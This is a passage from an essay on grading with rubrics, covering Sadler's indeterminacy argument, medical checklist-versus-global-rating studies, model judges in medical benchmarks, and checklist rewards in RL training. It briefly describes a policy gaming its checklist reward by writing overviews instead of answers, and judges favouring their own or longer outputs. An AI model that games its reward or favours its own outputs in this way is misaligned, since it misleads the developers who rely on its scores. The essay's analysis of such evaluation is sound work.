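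The education researcher Royce Sadler, one of many critics of classroom rubrics, argues that no preset list of criteria is ever complete. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) collected 93 critical passages from 27 publications and examined the evidence behind them. They found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence was neither direct nor strong, and that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. According to the summary in Campbell and Bokhove's *Revitalising rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson reply to Sadler that his evidence is mainly anecdotal.

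That reply is weaker than it sounds. Sadler's claim that lists are incomplete is partly logical, and a single good counterexample can establish it. The defenders' evidence is also thin in places. *What do we know about rubrics used in higher education?* finds that recommendations for using rubrics in universities rest on anecdotal evidence.

Panadero and Jonsson also cite a 2011 study by Bloxham and colleagues, in which university markers tended to reach an overall judgment first and turn to the criteria afterward. They use it to dispute Sadler's picture of markers who mechanically add up criteria. But if markers decide on a grade and then fill in the rubric to match, the criteria may contribute less to agreement between markers than the agreement figures suggest.

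Panadero and Jonsson also reply in their review that when students aim only at what the rubric lists, high stakes are largely the cause. Campbell and Bokhove add that most of the remaining criticisms disappear when teachers use rubrics for feedback rather than final grades. This defense doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the rubric score determines which behavior the model keeps.

### Physicians and model judges

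Most of the evidence on whether judges of language models agree comes from medicine. The usual starting point is HealthBench, for which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in all.

To test whether a model judge could stand in for a physician, HealthBench compared the judge's "met" or "not met" verdicts with physicians' verdicts, using a measure called macro-F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses the same measure. For each verdict, twice the number of cases in which both graders gave it is divided by the number of times one grader gave it plus the number of times the other did. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. For the two judges in the table above, "met" comes to 170/180 = 0.94 and "not met" to 10/20 = 0.50, so macro-F1 is 0.72. Because the measure gives the rare verdict as much weight as the common one, a judge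 that marked every response "met" would have a macro-F1 of only 0.47 against judge A, despite agreeing with it 90 percent of the time.

In *ClinConsensus*, two separate groups of physicians each graded 5,750 responses, with up to 30 verdicts per response. Agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven. The hard cases were often broadly plausible responses that left something implicit, such as when a patient should go to an emergency department. One physician may infer the threshold from the response while another wants it stated. A more exact criterion could settle that disagreement, but no criterion can anticipate every piece of advice that a response leaves partly unstated.

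Judges can disagree about much more when they have no written criteria. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two generations of the same frontier model graded how much each of 171 possible omissions from a clinical note would matter, and their kappa was 0.177. The disagreement was mostly in one direction, and of the 52 omissions the first model rated as supporting, the second rated 37 as critical. When two clinicians later checked grades that followed a written severity rubric, they matched 25 of 32 exactly and were never more than one grade away. The raters and material also differed, and one clinician was an author of the paper, so the improvement can't all be credited to the rubric. Still, a developer who switched from one model generation to the next without a rubric would have seen severity scores jump for no medical reason.

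A shared rubric doesn't make model judges interchangeable. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as judges on five clinical tasks. On one set of teaching cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 82 percent of the time, while the physicians agreed with one another 77 percent. But on a set of landmark diagnostic cases, the same model and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28 to 30 percent of the time. No unmodified model matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five tasks. The three proprietary judges also disagreed with one another when scoring the same responses against the same rubric.

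*AI Consilium* (2026) concludes that developers should validate a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that is good at noticing missing facts may be bad at deciding whether a treatment is appropriate. The paper cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges into a jury helped little. A single agreement figure for a whole benchmark can hide such differences between criteria. However, checking every criterion takes a lot of expert time. *ProfBench* (2025) explains that sets of expert-graded criteria tend to be small because qualified people are hard to recruit and each task takes them a long time. Its own set has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting.

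### Training with a list and without one

Agreement is useful in training only if it leads to a better model. Two experiments from 2025 compared rubric-like rewards with a single overall score.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) started with 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots. For each instruction, they collected responses of varying quality from four small models and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a checklist of the ways a response could fail. Each item had a weight from 0 to 100.

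The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two responses to each instruction. The larger model scored each response on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, to smooth out its inconsistencies. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a certain word appears, the experimenters averaged the program's result with the model's score. They combined the item scores into a weighted average for each response. They then kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy to prefer the response with the higher average.

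For comparison, they trained the same policy on preferences from two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and on preferences from the same 72B judge, given nearly the same prompt but no checklist. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests and compare the model's answers with those of another model.

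| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Judge without checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

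In the second and third rows, the same judge improved the policy on all five benchmarks when it had a checklist and made it worse on all five when it did not. The programs explain only part of this difference, because a version without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench. One of the paper's examples, in which the judge graded translations of "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, suggests what went wrong without a checklist. The judge without one gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a string of fragments from several languages. With a checklist item on whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

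The paper's title is still too strong. Three of the five benchmarks count how many stated requirements a response meets, which is very close to what the checklist trained the policy to do. On AlpacaEval, which uses overall preferences, Skywork did much better than the checklist and stayed ahead (41.5 to 37.1) after a correction for length. The reward models were also better at predicting which of two responses people would prefer. On safety questions in a standard test, Skywork picked the preferred response 93.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for the checklist score.

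In early runs with the checklists, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the experimenters added a general criterion to every checklist for whether the response addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone.

In the other experiment, *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues compared their method with single overall scores by training a policy on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing it on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9 percent when trained on a judge's unaided ratings from 1 to 10, and 31.7 percent when the judge could also see a reference answer. It scored 35.9 percent when trained with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers, and 34.8 percent with the physicians' rubrics.

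A rubric written without a reference answer gave 32.0 percent, practically the same as the reference answer without a rubric, and both were far better than an unguided rating. Apparently the judge does much better when it has something definite to compare the response with, whether a rubric or a reference answer, and somewhat better still when it has both.

These results fit the prediction research only in part. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and combined the criteria itself into one rating from 1 to 10. A weighted sum of separate verdicts did slightly worse overall, though Meehl and Dawes would have expected it to do better. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle. The gain in this experiment seems to have come from telling the judge what to look for.

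The rubrics also helped smaller, weaker judges most. Gunjal and colleagues asked judges of several sizes to choose between answers that practitioners had approved and deliberately altered versions of them, and a rubric improved every judge. In training runs with different judges, the policy trained with the smallest, Qwen-7B-Instruct, scored 0.047 higher with a rubric than without one. They also report that rubrics made results more consistent across judges, but the evidence is slight, because the spread in scores was 0.029 with rubrics (0.250 to 0.279) and 0.034 without them (0.220 to 0.254).

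GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main tests, so some of the improvement may come from the policy learning what that judge scores highly. Gunjal and colleagues partly address this by also testing policies trained on science rubrics on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. The rubric-trained policy scored up to 7 percent higher, in relative terms, than the one trained on unguided ratings. This gain is much smaller than the 31 percent they report on HealthBench, but a judge's preferences could not have produced it.

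### Criteria that other people can inspect

Fixed criteria also have advantages that don't depend on agreement figures. *Beyond Fairness and Consistency in Grading* (2020) cites the writing scholar Bob Broad's reasons for grading with rubrics: "legitimacy, affordability, and accountability". The testing company ETS tells its staff that test takers should at least get a clear explanation of how graders will assess their responses, and should see the rubrics well in advance where possible.

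The same reasoning applies when a model takes the test and its users have an interest in the result. A pharmacist who read the ibuprofen rubric could object that giving two points for naming an alternative painkiller will sometimes reward a suggestion that is wrong for the patient. The developer could then change that line. *PRBench* (2025) publishes a large set of expert criteria for legal and financial questions, so a lawyer who distrusts a model's score can check what earned it.

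Publishing a rubric before the test also guards against cheating that people can commit without noticing. Suppose a company compares its new model with a rival's and finds that its own writes more thorough answers, while the rival's writes more cautious ones. If the company chooses its criteria at this point, it will find good reasons to weight thoroughness heavily. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before it starts for much the same reason. The protection isn't complete, because a company can write five rubrics in advance and publish the one its model wins on.

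People can look at data before writing criteria and still make a fair comparison, as long as the list stops changing before anyone grades the responses being compared. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model read sample responses before writing each checklist. Policies trained on these checklists did better on two of three benchmarks than policies trained on checklists written from the instruction alone, and equally well on the third.

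Jönsson and Prins (2019), who edited the collection *Transparency in Assessment*, conclude that sharing criteria with students helps if the criteria indicate quality, meaning that they help students recognize good work rather than simply telling them what to do.

### Agreement that comes from looking at less

A skeptic could accept these agreement figures and reply that high agreement is easy to get. For example, suppose two people grade the earlier response that meets every criterion in the ibuprofen rubric but falsely states that the drug leaves the body within twenty minutes. Without the rubric, a pharmacist notices the false claim and gives the response 3 out of 10, while the other grader misses it and gives 9. When they grade it again with the rubric, both give 14 out of 14. They now agree perfectly because the pharmacist's knowledge no longer affects the score.

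A rubric can raise agreement by removing noise, such as one judge's preference for long answers, or by excluding something relevant that the better judge noticed. The agreement figure can be the same in both cases, so someone has to look at what the judges disagreed about before they had the rubric.

A fixed rubric can also shift disagreement from grading to writing the rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote their own rubrics for the same cases, and the researchers compared how these rubrics ranked outputs from one clinical AI system. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The median tau between pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across seven experiments. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that two rubrics disagree on the order of a quarter of the output pairs. Judges who share one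 of those rubrics might agree almost perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show a developer that another competent clinician's rubric would have reversed a quarter of the comparisons.

Qualitative researchers had a similar worry about their own quality checks. In the medical journal *BMJ*, Rosaline Barbour (2001) discussed the checklists that journals and reviewers were starting to apply to qualitative studies, with items such as having several people code the same data and asking participants to comment on the findings. Barbour thought checklists could be useful but warned that none of these "technical fixes" confers rigor in itself. She argued that they help only as part of a broader understanding of how to design a study and analyze its data, and that otherwise the checklist ends up dictating the research.

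Researchers kept writing checklists anyway. *Planning for and Assessing Rigor in Rapid Qualitative Analysis (PARRQA)* describes one from 2007 whose authors compiled 76 items from 22 earlier lists. The paper also reports the complaint that editors and reviewers can apply such lists too rigidly, expecting every study to address every item.

Barbour's warning applies well to rubric grading, because a benchmark can have physician-written criteria, a validated judge and a high macro-F1, and still leave out what makes advice safe. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) argue that even the layout of a classroom rubric can distort scores. They leave open whether graders assess work more validly with rubrics than with holistic judgments.

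Defenders of fixed procedures can point out that Meehl's formulas were technical fixes too, and they worked. Researchers knew this because they could check the predictions against what had happened, such as whether a prisoner broke parole or how well a student did. If a formula had left out something important, its predictions would have been worse, and comparing them with the experts' predictions could have exposed the problem.

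Most rubric grading has no such outcome to check against. *LiveMedBench* (2026), for example, tests its automated rubric scores by correlating them with a human "ground truth", the average of two physicians' scores. This can show whether the judge grades as physicians do, but not whether patients who followed the advice would have been better off, and it would miss any danger that both physicians overlooked. The GPQA result relies on an answer key, but developers use rubrics mainly for questions that have none. An equivalent test for the ibuprofen rubric would have to follow people who acted on high-scoring and low-scoring answers and count how many in each group bled.

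## Qualities that no listed criterion describes

A developer who notices the false claim that ibuprofen leaves the body within twenty minutes can improve the rubric by adding a criterion on accuracy. But in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Royce Sadler (2009) argues that any fixed list of criteria, including one improved this way, will lead to wrong grades for some works, even if its author is skilled and its graders make no mistakes. Panadero and Jonsson considered his evidence mainly anecdotal.

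### A sample from a larger pool

Sadler's argument is about open-ended work such as essays, designs and consultations with clients, where very different responses can be equally good. He excludes tasks for which a few measurable criteria exhaust the meaning of quality. A method for solving some class of technical problems, for example, may be good exactly to the extent that it is correct, efficient and robust. For open-ended work, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

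1. A rubric lists only some of the criteria that can matter to the quality of a work.
2. The quality of some works turns on a criterion outside the list.
3. The rules of grading forbid graders to count anything outside the list.
4. Therefore, graders who follow the rules will give some works the wrong grade.

Sadler supports the first premise with the number of criteria in use. Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12, but he had earlier collected more than 50 different criteria from such rubrics and could have collected more. Bob Broad later counted 89 among the writing teachers at a single university. A rubric short enough to use will leave out most of these criteria.

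Leaving criteria out does little harm when the listed criteria correlate with the missing ones. Students who organize an essay well often choose their words well too, so a grade for organization partly reflects style. The second premise is that this correlation sometimes fails. That is an empirical claim, and Sadler supports it with conversations with university teachers rather than with counts. He maintains that grading by preset criteria and grading holistically would produce different grades for many works, but he doesn't estimate what proportion, so we can't tell from his argument how often grading with a rubric gives an essay the wrong grade.

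The third premise holds for different reasons in the classroom and in training. A teacher who hands out criteria in advance has in effect promised to grade by them, so it would be unfair to mark an essay down for something the students were never told about. In training, the formula that adds up the judge's verdicts has no term for a quality outside the rubric. Nobody has promised the model that the criteria will stay fixed, so a developer can add a criterion partway through without wronging anyone, although scores from before and after the change will no longer be comparable.

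A rubric for a single prompt is also easier to write than Sadler's essay rubrics, because fewer criteria matter to one question about ibuprofen than to essays in general. But its author still can't foresee every false statement an answer might contain.

### When the total and the verdict disagree

In Sadler's account, markers rarely reread a whole work for each criterion, because that would take too long. They form an overall judgment while noting particular strengths and faults, and fill in the rubric afterward. Sometimes the rubric total doesn't match the overall judgment. A work the marker finds brilliant can miss the top grade because it isn't outstanding on every criterion, and a work that does well on every criterion can still seem mediocre.

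In some of these cases, the marker knows exactly which quality the list omits, and that quality turns out to be crucial. In others, the marker senses a quality of the work as a whole but can't name it.

Some markers accept the total anyway. Others trust their overall verdict and adjust the criterion scores until the total matches it. A 1963 book on research in written composition described beginners who chose a total from their general impression and then divided it among the categories. Sadler found that teachers were reluctant to tell students or colleagues about such adjustments, though many would discuss them in confidence with a researcher.

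These adjustments make the feedback misleading. A student may read that an essay was weak on structure when the marker disliked something the rubric doesn't mention. The adjustments may also help explain Sadler's observation that markers often agree on a grade while differing substantially on the separate criteria.

Whether or not the practice is dishonest, it protects unusual work from an incomplete list of criteria. A model judge that checks criteria one at a time, while a formula computes the total, can't protect such work, and the more faithfully it applies the rubric, the more an omission affects the score.

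The markers' overall verdicts may still be wrong. An essay can seem brilliant because its author sounds confident. The experts in Meehl's studies also trusted their impressions, and the formulas usually predicted at least as well as they did.

### Testing whether a list is sufficient

Sadler proposes a stringent test. A list of criteria is sufficient if nobody can find, create or adapt either of these:

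- a work that is undoubtedly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion
- a work that is clearly strong on every criterion but isn't of high quality

Excelling on every listed criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for quality, because an outstanding work can fall short on one criterion and a poor work can do well on all of them.

The response with the twenty-minute claim meets every criterion in the ibuprofen rubric, yet it is dangerous. The rubric can also underrate a good response. Another response might warn about ibuprofen, ask whether the pain came on suddenly and whether the user's legs feel weak or numb, and tell the user to call a doctor at once if the answer is yes. The question checks for bleeding near the spine, a rare emergency that can cause back pain in people who take blood thinners. A doctor might well consider this the best answer, but it would lose two points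 for not naming another painkiller and earn nothing for the question.

Developers can run this test more easily than teachers could in 2009, because they can ask a language model to write bad answers that meet every criterion. The test can show that a list is insufficient, but not that it is sufficient, because a search that finds no counterexamples may not have been thorough enough. Someone also has to decide, without using the list, which works are undoubtedly outstanding. The test is too strict for rubrics with optional items, which an excellent response may reasonably skip. For training, the poor responses with full marks matter most, because training reinforces them.

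How to fix an omission depends on why the criterion is missing. If the rubric's author didn't foresee it, as with the twenty-minute claim, reading more responses helps. But the author may have left it out deliberately to keep the rubric short. The ibuprofen rubric has no criteria for stomach ulcers or kidney disease, both of which make the drug riskier. A pharmacist could add a dozen such criteria if the developer were willing to pay for the extra judging.

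Some criteria are missing because rubric writers can't put them into words. Sadler thinks that in young fields, critics may recognize a quality long before anyone coins a term for it, and describe it with metaphors until then. Other qualities may be impossible to state even in principle. Here he draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and pass on by sharing that experience rather than by explaining it. An experienced nurse may recognize a reassuring tone immediately but be unable to write a criterion that separates it from a patronizing one. Examples might convey the difference to a judge where a definition can't. However, it is hard to tell whether a quality is impossible to describe or just hasn't been described yet.

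### Checklists and global ratings in medical examinations

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall ratings for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between timed stations, where they interview a patient (often an actor) or carry out a procedure. An examiner scores them with a checklist of actions, a global rating of the whole performance, or both. According to *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a panel of experts usually agrees on the checklist items, but it is often unclear from the resulting score whether a poor performance came from a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning. Global ratings can be subjective and biased.

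Two students might each ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision, one because something the patient said suggests a migraine and the other because they ask every patient the same questions. Both get the checklist points, although a doctor watching them would see a clear difference in skill. In *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations*, some students admitted to asking questions they thought irrelevant to the diagnosis to try to raise their checklist score. One explained, "I thought that would be a mark on the sheet".

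A 1999 study by the psychiatrist Brian Hodges and colleagues made this weakness well known. Fourteen medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practicing family doctors each interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes. The practicing doctors got the highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores. This may be because experienced doctors skip questions that earlier answers have made unnecessary. On a checklist that gives a point for each question, they lose the point just as if they had forgotten to ask.

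Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, looked for a better list that might capture what the experienced doctors were doing. They took interviews by the same three kinds of participants and classified every utterance as a question, an empathic comment, a summary and so on. Questions made up 76 percent of the students' utterances and 67 percent of the experts'. Only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the signs of expertise were too subtle to count and classify. Expertise may be hard to list in this way, or the groups of 14 may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

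In surgery, Regehr and colleagues (1998) found a milder version of the problem. They had 53 residents with one to six years of training perform simulated operations at eight stations. At each station, a surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating. Checklist scores accounted for 58 percent of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71 percent. More experienced residents scored higher on the checklist, but it missed part of what they had learned.

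Regehr and colleagues saw a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of how the operations had turned out, an outside check that most rubric grading lacks. This makes it less likely that the surgeons were rewarding a confident manner, which also grows with experience. Filling in the checklist first did not make a surgeon's global rating any more reliable or valid.

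Later results are more favorable to checklists. Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that the belief that checklists are insensitive to expertise comes mainly from those two psychiatric interviews. They examined internal medicine residents in their first four years of training at 27 stations, using both checklists and ratings. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13 stations. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound. Both methods distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. Its items used a five-point scale instead of the usual yes or no, which may explain why it did so well.

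A 2015 systematic review covered 45 studies that used both checklists and global ratings, mostly in simulated surgery and other procedures. Agreement between examiners was about the same with checklists (0.81) as with global ratings (0.78). Global ratings were more consistent across stations (0.80 against 0.69), and the average correlation between the two methods was 0.76. The correlation can be much lower for an individual checklist. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which covered 144 trainees, checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with global ratings and no significant correlation with a knowledge test.

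Experts did worse on checklists in psychiatric interviews, where much of the skill lies in choosing what to ask, but the evidence does not support a general rule that they do worse. Checklists can work well for procedures whose steps every competent person follows. Language models receive both kinds of request. A rubric can list the steps for using an inhaler, but answering a vague message from someone who has felt tired for months takes the kind of selection that lost experts marks on Hodges's checklist. The global ratings in these studies also came from expert examiners, so they don't support asking a weak judge for its general impression.

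### Longer lists, catch-all criteria and broad principles

Sadler argues that writing longer lists of criteria doesn't solve the problem. In his view, splitting quality into more parts makes it harder to put the whole back together, because the relations between the parts get lost. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and any of these may matter in a way that the separate criteria don't show. For example, a response to the ibuprofen question can earn points for naming another painkiller and for advising the user to ask a pharmacist, even if it tells the user to try the painkiller first and ask only if it doesn't work.

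Adding criteria can also make a checklist worse. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, cite earlier research on scoring physical examinations, in which checklists limited to items that help a doctor decide between competing diagnoses gave more generalizable scores than checklists that covered everything. Exhaustive lists give many points for things that any diligent beginner does. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* likewise recommends items that are relevant, supported by evidence and clinically discriminating. It still makes sense to add a criterion for a serious fault that someone has found, but these results count against adding criteria just for completeness.

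Another reply is to keep the list and add one criterion for overall quality. Sadler objects that this counts some things twice, because overall quality includes whatever the other criteria cover. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric gains a fifth criterion, "is a good answer overall", worth 5 points. A response that omits the bleeding warning will probably lose 5 points for the omission and 5 more for not being good overall, which doubles the weight of the warning.

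But the new criterion also puts the safer response ahead, provided the judge recognizes the twenty-minute claim as false. The maximum is now 19 points, so the response with that claim falls from 14/14 to 14/19, or 0.74. The response that gave the bleeding warning and an alternative, but no advice to see a pharmacist, rises from 11/14 to 16/19, or 0.84. Any weight above 3 would give the same ranking. With a weight below 3, the response with the false claim would still score higher. With a very large weight, the other criteria would hardly matter and the score would be close to a holistic judgment.

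Narrower wording, such as "contains no serious error that the other criteria fail to cover", avoids most of the double counting. Perhaps a second criterion could cover unlisted merits. The judge still has to notice the error without being told what to look for.

The most radical reply is to write down broad aims, explain the reasons for them, and trust the judge or the model to work out what they require. Two leading developers moved in this direction in 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. According to the constitution, rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they can't anticipate every situation. One example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics. A model that followed this rule even when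 it didn't help the person might learn to care more about protecting itself than about meeting the person's needs. The same could happen if a developer applied the ibuprofen rubric's criterion of three points for mentioning a pharmacist or doctor to every medical prompt.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized its guidelines for model behavior around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover.

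Broad aims leave fewer gaps than narrow criteria. A list of five values can still have gaps, but a false claim about ibuprofen clearly violates honesty and harm minimization, even though neither value mentions the drug. However, neither document is a scoring scheme. To train on one, a developer needs some way to turn "care" into a number, and two judges may disagree about what care requires, just as they may disagree about whether a dose "suits this person's situation". A judge can also overlook the false claim, even though the values cover it.

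Anthropic also keeps fixed rules for certain especially high-stakes cases, and OpenAI wants its models to use their judgment within boundaries that the company sets. Fixed rules are sensible where a single violation would be disastrous, because predictable behavior then matters more than handling every unusual case well.

### Judging the whole response

Holistic judgment uses no preset list of criteria. As Sadler describes it, the grader reads the work, notices the features that stand out, judges its overall quality and only then explains the grade. The explanation mentions criteria, but they emerge from the reading. The grader can consider anything in the work, so one who knows how long ibuprofen stays in the body can mark the answer down for the false claim.

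Sadler doesn't think traditional holistic grading is good enough either. Researchers have documented its faults since the 1920s. Graders get tired and careless, drift toward leniency or severity, and judge an average essay more harshly after a run of good ones. Their knowledge of a student's personality or diligence affects the grade, and the student's race or gender can affect it too. Sadler suspects that many of these faults also affect judgments on separate criteria.

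Model judges often favor long or polished answers. In the experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, correcting for length roughly halved the Skywork reward model's lead over checklists on AlpacaEval. Judges without a list also miss things that a list would have pointed out, as happened when the garbled Spanish translation received full marks.

Rubrics and holistic judges both miss some qualities, but a rubric misses the same ones every time, while a judge's lapses vary more. Averaging several judges can cancel some of these lapses, but not a bias they all share, such as a preference for longer responses. Holistic verdicts are still useful to developers who train on rubrics, because judges without a rubric sometimes prefer the model as it was before that training.

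Comparative judgment removes one source of disagreement by asking only which of two works is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the idea in the 1920s, and examiners have used it to grade essays. A harsh marker and a lenient one may give the same essay very different scores and still agree that it beats another. After many such choices, a statistical model places all the works on one scale. Elo ratings, which come from chess, do this with the formula

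probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

*WorkFactory* (2026) uses a model judge to compare AI systems on professional tasks. The paper's own model, WorkPilot-27B, scores 1612, and Qwen3.6-27B scores 975. On the usual Elo scale, this 637-point gap means the judge would choose WorkPilot's work about 97.5 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

Comparisons have drawbacks as a reward. If both answers are dangerous, one of them still wins. The number of pairs also grows quickly. 16 responses to a prompt form 120 pairs, although a developer doesn't need to compare them all.

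*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is probably the most ambitious use of holistic comparison for language models. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work by models and people. They had no list of criteria to add up, and often considered structure, style and relevance as well as correctness.

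The experts also explained their choices. After reading the verdicts, the researchers developed categories for the explanations, much as in open coding. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting.

Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average, and the design called for nine per task for each model, or nearly 2,000 comparisons to evaluate one model. Agreement between experts averaged only 71 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores. On this measure, two people choosing at random between win and loss would average 50 percent, and two choosing at random among win, tie and loss would average 56 percent. Expert verdicts are therefore informative, but a single verdict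 is a noisy measure of quality.

The comparisons weren't fully blind either, because some outputs contained clues to which model wrote them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Presentation also affected the results. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly and gave it a long list of instructions about layout, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain was deserved, since the model had been leaving black squares in more than half of its PDFs, but an overall verdict doesn't show how much of it came from appearance.

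Overall verdicts can also hide how bad a failure is. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's. The experts judged the work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3 percent of their ratings, and judged GPT-5's version better in 23 percent. A win rate counts all of these cases as losses. A rubric with a large negative weight for dangerous advice would have separated the catastrophic cases from the rest if its author had foreseen the danger. GDPval also leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, where an expert's unwritten standards might be most valuable.

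Because experts are expensive, developers also use models to make these comparisons. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time. The grader was a version of GPT-5, and it did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models tend to favor their own responses. *WorkFactory* instructs its judge not to guess which system wrote a submission or to favor one because of its position. It also tells the judge to consider correctness, completeness, usability and professional quality, so even this overall verdict starts from a short list of broad criteria.

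*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that three model judges agreed with one another on 72 to 77 percent of GDPval comparisons. One of them matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72 percent), about as often as the experts matched each other. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 85 percent.

Experts disagree so often that a piece of work may not have a correct grade at all. Sadler assumes that it has a "true" one, which a grading method can approach or miss, and he admits that this begs the question. He answers that holistic judgment can take in everything a rubric does and more, so the "fuller" picture is the truer one. This doesn't follow, because a judge who also favors long answers takes more into account but judges the quality of the work less accurately. Sadler accepts that the faults of preset criteria don't establish a case for holistic grading,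 and that one holistic judgment can be checked only against other subjective judgments.

Without a true grade, his conclusion weakens to the claim that a rubric and a competent judge will sometimes disagree. That may be all we can conclude when the answers are two poems, but many unlisted criteria concern facts rather than taste. Ibuprofen takes hours to leave the body, so a rubric that gives full marks to the answer with the twenty-minute claim is mistaken, even if nobody can say exactly what grade that answer deserves.

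## Who writes the criteria and what they overlook

Any short list of criteria omits something, and the omissions depend on who writes it. A pharmacist writing the ibuprofen rubric might forget that the user mainly wants to sleep tonight, while a patient might not know that kidney disease matters. Such gaps are easier to fix than the omission of qualities nobody can put into words, because another author could have supplied the missing criterion.

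### Insiders' and outsiders' categories

The linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms "etic" and "emic" in 1954 from the endings of "phonetic" and "phonemic". English speakers hear the p in "pin" and the p in "spin" as the same sound, but a phonetician writes them down as two sounds because only the first comes with a puff of air. In Hindi, the same difference can distinguish two words. Etic categories are those that an outside observer brings to a group, often to compare it with other groups, and emic categories are those that the group's own members use.

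A physician's categories are etic to a patient, meaning that they come from outside the patient's own point of view. A physician might expect a good answer about ibuprofen to name the bleeding risk and ask about kidney disease. The patient might want to know, in plain words, what to take tonight and whether the two tablets from this morning did any harm. If the physician writes the rubric alone, an answer that the patient can't use could get full marks. A dangerous answer could also get full marks under a rubric written only by the patient, if it is clear and kind.

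The terms are relative, since physicians are insiders in medicine and have emic categories of their own. They also don't depend on when someone writes the criteria. A patient can write criteria before seeing any response, and a physician can think of one while reading a response. Developers can therefore include patients' criteria and still fix the list in advance.

### Dietitians, clients and models

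Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, had experts, lay users and language models write criteria for the same six prompts, three about nutrition and three about school algebra. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The ten lay users had all received help from such professionals. The five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had deliberately minimal instructions. Each person and model first wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then read three model-generated answers and revised or extended the list. The researchers sorted the criteria by open coding.

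One prompt concerned a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. A dietitian wanted the answer to set a daily fluid goal in ounces equal to half her weight in pounds. A lay user wanted a basic explanation of the disease and its effects. A model wrote a criterion calling for "clear, actionable dietary advice" for the woman, which does little more than restate the prompt.

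The counts for nutrition show what each group tended to overlook. Each cell gives the average number of criteria per author before and after reading the answers:

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
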